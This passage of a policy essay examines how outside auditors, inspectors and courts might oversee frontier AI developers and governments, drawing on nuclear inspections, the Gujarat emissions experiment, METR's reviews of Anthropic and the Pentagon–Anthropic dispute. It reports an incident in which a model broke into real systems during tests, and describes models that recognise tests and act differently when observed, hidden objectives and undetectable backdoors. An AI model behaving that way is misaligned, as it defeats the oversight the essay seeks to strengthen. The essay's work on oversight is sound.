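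An auditor also has to check how a system is used, as well as its paperwork. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while people start using it for something else. A tool that summarises documents may end up ranking them, or staff may defer to a tool meant only to advise them. If the council approved a model to check researchers' code, the auditor should ask whether the model now decides which experiments to run.

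### Records that reveal tampering

A developer can usually change its own records, but a tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. A computer turns each entry into a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash. If the developer changes the entry for run 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry for run 401.

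The developer could get around this by recalculating every later entry, which might take seconds. But if it has to send the council the latest hash every evening, the council will notice that the rewritten log doesn't match the hashes it already holds. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the runs, so the developer can send them without giving away secrets.

Hashing the log protects only what someone entered in it. If the developer never logs a run, or logs a forbidden run as a "routine test", all the hashes still match and the log looks perfect.

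Web browsers have partly solved the problem of missing log entries for website certificates, the digital documents that show a site is genuine. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of entry in public tamper-evident logs. AI chips could in principle be designed to run large jobs only with similar proof that the jobs were logged. That would be much harder to enforce, because the developer controls the chips and employs the people who configure them.

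The auditor can also compare the log with the data centre's computing capacity, which is harder for the developer to hide. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours of computing over 30 days. If the logged runs account for 6.3 million, the developer has to explain the other 900,000. Some chips will have been idle or broken, and electricity bills and maintenance records can help show how many. Nuclear inspectors account for material in much the same way.

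Even an honest company may not know what its own records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the model's activity but missed another set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

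This counts in favour of audits, since preparing for an outsider led the company to discover its mistake. It also shows why an auditor shouldn't accept the company's list of relevant files without checking it.

### What a random sample can show

An auditor rarely has time to examine every run. Suppose the developer logs 1,000 runs in a year and 20 of them broke the council's conditions. If the auditor examines 100 runs chosen at random, each bad run has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, but the chance that all 20 are left out is only about 12%. The auditor therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

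| Runs that broke the conditions | Chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 20, all logged | 88% |
| 5, all logged | 41% |
| 1, logged | 10% |
| 20, none logged | 0% |

If 20 of 1,000 runs are bad, an auditor who checks 100 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. That figure doesn't hold if the developer picks the sample, because it can hand over 100 of the 980 clean runs. It also doesn't hold if the developer leaves the 20 bad runs out of the log, because the auditor could then examine every entry and find nothing. The auditor should draw the sample, and only after the log for that period has closed, so that the developer can't alter the records of the chosen runs in advance.

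The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls to about 64%.

Checking a sample of training runs is likely to catch a developer that breaks the rules often, but it can easily miss a single violation. That is a serious limitation, because one long training run might be enough to give the developer a permanent lead. The auditor should examine all the largest runs and sample only the rest.

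### Iraq's undeclared sites

Checks on known chips and logged runs can't reveal a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Nuclear inspectors discovered in Iraq how serious this problem was.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors, working mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre, accounted for all the nuclear material Iraq had declared. But Iraq was also working on a bomb. It did some of this work in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors didn't visit, and was building uranium enrichment plants at undeclared sites.

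The inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. In June 1991 they caught up with a convoy carrying enrichment equipment away, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In earlier inspections, they had been careful to check whether declared material was missing, but the more important question was whether Iraq had declared everything.

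The agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also swipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of nuclear material. A government that cleans out a laboratory may not remove every particle, so this evidence is harder to control than paperwork.

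The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections is in force in more than 140 countries, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021. The countries that most need checking may therefore be able to refuse it.

The equivalent for AI would be to give auditors sales records from chipmakers, power data from electricity companies and usage records from cloud providers. Auditors could then look for undeclared computing power and visit unlisted sites at short notice. But software leaves no physical trace like uranium dust, and a developer could rent chips through another company. Reports from concerned employees may be the best evidence of a hidden site.

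### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of the work. Engineers later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely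 their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

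Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The setting was also favourable, with hundreds of plants, many auditors, and smoke that anyone with the right equipment could measure again. By contrast, only a few companies build frontier models, and few people are qualified to audit them. Random assignment matters less when there are three candidates and all of them know the company well. The council could still choose the auditor itself, pay from a levy and have a second team repeat part of the work.

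The plants presumably cut their pollution because the reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down. More honest reports would have mattered less if nobody with that power had read them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is probably the closest anyone has come to a public outside audit of a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of the reports.

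These reviews have found faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's case that the risk from Claude automating research was very low. Anthropic had based part of this case on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

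In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) considered the danger that models might act against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

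The reviewers had read an internal version of the report that included examples Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that trust in such a document depends on the company not leaving anything out without saying so.

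For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. Anthropic then widened METR's access. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that from mid-October six METR staff could use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

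Anthropic could withhold evidence from readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They said that 1.3 or three times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. Outsiders can't judge that range for themselves without the redacted evidence.

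Brinsa also compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible but sounded firmer than the company's own analysis supported. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

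METR's access is good by industry standards, and its criticism has been frank. But the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and no particular action has to follow if METR concludes that a risk is high. The reviews are much better evidence of what an auditor can find when a company largely cooperates than of what it would find if the company were hiding something.

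### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) suggests the law may mark a shift from disclosure to verification by outsiders.

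The auditor gets fairly strong rights of access. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can impose security and confidentiality rules. The law requires auditors to be competent, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors are also screened for conflicts of interest. A summary by the software supplier Carahsoft adds that they can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the report also goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

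However, the developer still picks the auditor and pays the fee, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Even an auditor who owns no shares in the developer may want next year's contract. Illinois could fix this fairly easily by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors from an approved list.

The audit's scope is a bigger problem. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the safety rules that developers write for themselves. The imaginary company whose daily retraining would never trigger the criteria it wrote could pass this audit every year. An auditor can recommend improvements, but someone other than the developer should set the thresholds that matter most.

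Latham & Watkins reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer might choose to pay this fine too rather than comply.

The White House accord of September 2026 also includes outside auditors. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce any of this.

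Under the accord, an auditor who discovered a secret training run would report it to directors of the company responsible. Financial auditors of public companies also report to a board committee, but they publish an opinion for shareholders as well, and a separate regulator inspects their work. The accord's arrangement could help honest directors whose chief executive was deceiving them, but it would be of little use if the directors already knew about the run.

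| | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | The developer, within limits on conflicts of interest | In practice, the company |
| What the auditor can see | From one internal report to near-employee access | Everything reasonably necessary | Left to the company |
| Who receives the findings | The public, subject to redactions | State officials in full, the public in part | A committee of the company's board |
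| Consequence of a bad finding | Public criticism | Possible fines | The committee should see that someone fixes it |

### Audits and secrets

Developers object that audits expose secrets. Anthropic described its redactions in November as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made a similar argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. The objection has some merit. If the details would help rivals build stronger models sooner, publishing them could make the race more dangerous. An auditor's computer would also be an attractive target for spies.

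The usual reply is that an auditor can see a secret without publishing it. The Additional Protocol lets countries protect commercially sensitive details during a visit, for example by covering a display, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. An AI auditor could similarly read files in a secure room at the company and take nothing away. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so. Telling readers whether hidden evidence affected the conclusions is useful and takes little effort, and every auditor could do it.

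Outsiders can't check an auditor's reasoning when the evidence behind it is redacted. METR acknowledged that the November redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A second auditor with access to the same files would help, and so would an official who could reject redactions that protect the company's reputation rather than a real secret. Both would increase the number of people who could leak something. That risk seems worth taking for models that could give a developer a permanent lead, but not for every routine product.

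### Audits as cover

A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes a dangerous company look safe. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and that it would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them.

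Gyges is right about METR's formal position. But METR told the public at least twice in 2026 that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which an organisation that existed mainly to provide cover would probably not have done. METR has also traditionally refused payment from the companies it evaluates, although it has accepted free access to their models. Its reviews are useful evidence about Anthropic, but a politician or investor could wrongly treat them as proof that someone is in control.

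How much a clean audit report should reassure the council depends on the share of dominance-seekers the audit catches. Of the 100 developers in the cheap-talk example, 20 seek dominance. If all 80 honest developers pass and the audit catches only a fifth of the dominance-seekers, the other 16 pass too, so a developer with a clean report still has about a 17% chance of being a dominance-seeker. With an audit that catches 90% of them, the chance would be about 2%. A developer that passed either one could advertise that it had passed an independent audit.

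Auditors should therefore publish whether they found a violation and an estimate of how often they would catch one. They could measure this by having a separate team hide fake violations in the records, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. This works reasonably well for forbidden training runs but is much harder for broad claims about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standard claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger.

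Her objection is a good reason to start with narrower questions of fact, such as whether the company connected the model to the research systems on day 12. The broader question of whether the model is safe may be a matter of judgment.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The cheating came to light after researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving.

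An AI model might behave well in a test for similar reasons, without anyone programming it to. Models can often recognise a test from its wording or artificial setting. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests of good behaviour that companies report.

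Researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars in ordinary use, and auditors can take a similar approach with an AI model. They can examine a random sample of what the model did for the company's own staff, or build tests from real tasks so that the tests are hard to distinguish from real work. This is a considerable improvement, but a model might still behave well until it meets a rare opportunity that no sample contains.

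The objection has less force against an audit of the company. A model's good behaviour in tests doesn't change the company's electricity bill or the date on which an engineer gave the model access. But this holds only if the model can't edit the records. AI now writes much of the leading companies' code, so the log should be kept on a separate system where the model and its developer can add entries but can't change or delete existing ones.

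Auditors will also need AI to read the evidence. Anthropic had 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so it applied an automatic filter and then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that remained. That was sensible for a company searching for its own mistakes, but an outside auditor who suspected the company, or Claude, would have to repeat at least part of the search with a different developer's model.

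### Models with a hidden interest

The hardest case for an auditor is a model with a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe, because it might behave perfectly until a particular person, date or situation triggers the hidden behaviour.

Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an aim it would not admit to, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. One experiment with a fairly mild hidden aim can't establish a general success rate, but it suggests that auditors' success depends heavily on their access.

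Testing from the outside has a more basic limit, which is that a clean result can't rule out a hidden interest. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal. For some simpler kinds of model, even someone who can inspect the whole model can't find the trigger. The proof doesn't show that anyone has done this to a frontier model, or that a complicated loyalty would be easy to plant this way.

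An auditor has a better chance of catching people who secretly tamper with an AI system than of finding the tampering by examining the system. They would need to change the training data, the code or the finished model, and a complete, tamper-evident record would show who changed what. Requiring approval from two people in different teams would prevent anyone from making such a change alone. The auditor could also retrain a small part of the system from the recorded data and check that the result matched. These measures are weakest when the company's leaders are responsible for the tampering, because they may be able to direct both teams and decide what goes into the record.

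An audit can make a hidden loyalty harder to plant and easier to discover, but it can't prove that a model has none. Even after a clean audit, an army or ministry would need the several independent suppliers that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

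## When the overseer is the one seeking dominance

The army or ministry that buys an AI system may want dominance too. A government that can inspect a developer's models, stop its plans and switch off its computers can restrain a dangerous company. It can also use those powers to punish a company that criticises it, or to take the company's best model and use it against political opponents. Officials can say that any of this protects national security. That is often harder to check than a company's claim to serve the public, because officials can keep the evidence secret and judges are reluctant to question them about military matters.

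### Capture and its reverse

An overseeing body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A favourable rule may be worth millions to a company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the company lobbies much harder than the customers do. The regulator also relies on the industry for information, and its staff may hope to work in that industry later. Between 1938 and 1978, the board that regulated American airlines admitted no new major carriers.

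Rulers can also misuse an agency that no company has captured. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of several hundred staff and supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. The tax service had good reasons to have the power to audit people. Walters locked the list in his safe and did nothing, with the treasury secretary's support.

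Many safeguards against capture make this second danger worse.

| Safeguard | How it helps against capture by companies | How a ruler could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers can easily dismiss regulators | A minister can remove officials who serve the industry | A minister can remove officials who refuse an improper order |
| Regulators have broad discretion | Companies find fewer loopholes | Officials can pursue critics and spare friends |
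| Officials can't take jobs in the industry later | They have less reason to please companies | Their careers depend more on the government |
| Government inspectors have full access to models | The regulator relies less on what companies tell it | Officials can obtain powerful models for themselves |

Job security would protect an official like Walters from an angry president, and it would have helped the dismissed inspectors general, but it also keeps a captured official in place.

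The council should therefore draw its members from several sources. Suppose a minister appoints two of the seven members and the developer has its usual two allies. If the minister wants the model as much as the developer does, the plan starts with four of the five votes it needs, and the other three members can stop it only if they all refuse. If the minister appointed three members, the plan would start with all five votes. A government that is also the developer's customer should appoint at most two members.

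### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government used two national security laws against Anthropic after the company refused to change its contract terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target by itself.

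In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

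Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had just written the memorandum describing Anthropic as hostile. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here," referring to the latest draft of the contract.

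### What each side said it was protecting

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a good argument behind this, because voters choose the president and Congress and can replace them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a commander relies on an AI system and its supplier decides during a war that an operation breaks the supplier's terms, soldiers could die. Michael's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

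Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, puts its case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This is partly an argument against dominance, because if one company's model were far ahead of the others, its terms of service could become rules for the army that voters could not change.

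Anthropic said it was defending democratic values. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of millions of people's lives. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and Anthropic, as its maker, is well placed to judge that. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

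Each side's ability to escape the other's power matters more here than its sincerity. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's terms by buying elsewhere, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic could escape the designation only by persuading a court or giving in. So in February 2026 the government's conduct was closer to dominance than the company's. That could change if Anthropic gained a decisive lead. A company is also an unreliable guardian of civil liberties, since Anthropic can drop its last two restrictions as it dropped the others. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so they no longer depended on a contract.

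### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
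| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before acting. She wrote that invoking national security did not give the government "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also tested the security claim against the evidence. Michael's four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon was running it, and couldn't see what users asked it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model themselves. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier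 than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon would also need new versions, so Anthropic's future training choices mattered even if the company couldn't access the current model. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

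In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly calls the law a potentially coercive tool in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

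Katsas's approach ignores motive, as do the rules about position that seemed useful against developers. A rule that ignores motive is safe only if someone without a stake applies it and its consequences are limited. The rule that makes a judge step aside for owning one share, for example, applies to a single case and punishes nobody. Hegseth, however, was a party to the contract dispute, and he also judged the risk, chose the penalty and declared the urgency that let him act before hearing Anthropic's side. The appeals court held that any error in skipping the advance hearing was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to him and lost. An independent official should have decided whether Anthropic was a risk, while the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else.

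On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

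### Dividing authority

One answer is to keep any single government body from holding all the power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federalised, polycentric architecture for AI, meaning that several bodies make decisions independently and none controls all the rest. It divides society into four kinds of actor (people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems) and maps five kinds of power among them: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Each kind of actor would check the others, much as branches and levels of government do under a federal constitution.

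Dividing authority can help or hurt, depending on what each body can do alone. Suppose four agencies each have an independent 10% chance of being controlled by a dominance-seeker. If all four must agree before the government can punish a developer, the chance that dominance-seekers control every vote is 0.01%. If any one of them can punish the developer alone, the chance that at least one could misuse the power is about 34%. Hegseth had two laws available, and after losing under one he could still exclude Anthropic under the other. Using a power that can do harm should therefore require several bodies to agree, while more than one body can hold the powers to inspect, publish and suspend.

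Federalism gives some protection against federal neglect. If a president's officials stop enforcing AI rules, California, New York and Illinois can still enforce their own. But states have no authority over how the Pentagon uses a model.

Counting AI systems as a fourth actor seems less promising. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they are describing what these systems do, not calling them persons. But an AI system can't act as an independent check on a company or ministry that trains it, and it might have a hidden loyalty to somebody else. They also acknowledge that their proposal depends on existing liberal-democratic institutions. A ruler who has taken over the courts and the legislature could keep all the separate bodies and appoint their heads.

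### Outside groups and courts

Outside groups can challenge a government even when its own agencies won't. Outsiders need to be able to organise and get independent information, and different bodies need to hold different powers. Cohen and Suzor ask this of companies, and it applies to governments too.

In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit listed fifteen outside briefs for the company and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. This support didn't win the case, because the judges had to decide what a law meant and were free to disagree with all fifteen briefs. Some of the supporters were trade associations that stood to gain from weaker government powers over their members. A council that listens to outside groups should ask who funds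 them, or companies could use contestation as another way to capture it.

Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued. Once the government had to produce them, it backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. A company or campaign group that couldn't afford a lawsuit would never have learned how thin the evidence was.

Courts can also be slow. According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the California court blocked the government's measures on 27 March. That was only about three weeks after the formal designation, but the court's final ruling took another five months. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and didn't want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted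 in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If judges usually reason this way, a government can do the most with its emergency powers during a war, and governments help decide when they are at war.

A law that creates an AI council should let a judge examine secret evidence in private and suspend a penalty within days. It should also make the government prove that milder measures wouldn't work. In Anthropic's case, the milder measure would have been to let the contract end.

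### When staff refuse

Walters refused almost alone, but staff can also refuse together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract.

Refusal has limits even without AI. The Pentagon found replacements for both Google and Anthropic. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy left office after refusing to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon, but the next official in line dismissed him. Refusal works best when the person who refuses is hard to replace, or when many people have to take part and any of them can make the order public.

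Automation weakens that second protection. Suppose an unlawful surveillance programme needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and the programme needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. This is one route to the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The public should worry even if no official is planning anything, because the protection gradually disappears as agencies automate ordinary work to save money.

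Claude sometimes refuses requests, and a model trained to refuse unlawful orders might replace some of the lost protection, since it couldn't be threatened with dismissal. But letting the developer decide what the model refuses would give the developer some of the power over the army that Hegseth complained about, and a ministry that made the decision could remove any refusal that got in its way. It would be better for the legislature to set the rules openly, an outside auditor to test whether the model follows them, and at least two institutions to approve any change. Even then, a ministry could secretly use a different model without those rules, so some orders should still require a human signature.

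### The Baruch Plan

Every safeguard described so far assumes that somebody, such as a court or a legislature, has authority over the participants. States may have no such overseer, as diplomats found when they first tried to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines, and inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

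Baruch insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to block the punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. Otherwise the ban wouldn't have bound the five countries with vetoes, which included those best able to build a bomb.

The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls to follow. A country acting in good faith might have had the same objections. Under the plan, America would have kept its bombs until the controls satisfied it, while everyone else opened their territory to inspectors. Most members of the United Nations were also closer to America than to the Soviet Union, so a majority could have found the Soviet Union guilty whether or not it had cheated. But the Soviet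 Union also had a bad-faith reason to refuse, because it was secretly building a bomb, which it tested in August 1949. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect because the Soviet Union didn't agree to it.

A veto protects an outnumbered country from a false accusation, but it also protects a guilty country, because the voting rule applies whether or not the accusation is true. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft, thought the argument over the veto was unnecessary. He reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, no vote in New York would stop it, and the other countries would have to respond themselves. His draft relied more on warning. It would have spread nuclear plants among several countries, so that a government seizing those on its territory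 would alert the others, which would have plants of their own.

An AI treaty could spread data centres in the same way. It could also let technical experts chosen by both blocs decide whether a country had broken the rules, without a vote by the accused, and fix the penalty in advance, perhaps a stop to deliveries of new AI chips. A country has less need for a veto if it knows the worst a hostile majority can do to it. But experts can be captured too, and the dispute over snapback shows that a country that expects to lose may deny that the procedure is valid.

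### A shared project with fixed votes

If AGI gave its owner an overwhelming lead, the project that built it could become a world government without anyone having planned one. Forethought proposes a project run by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. In its note, it describes these views as weakly held and claims only that the danger of an accidental world government strengthens the case for such a project.

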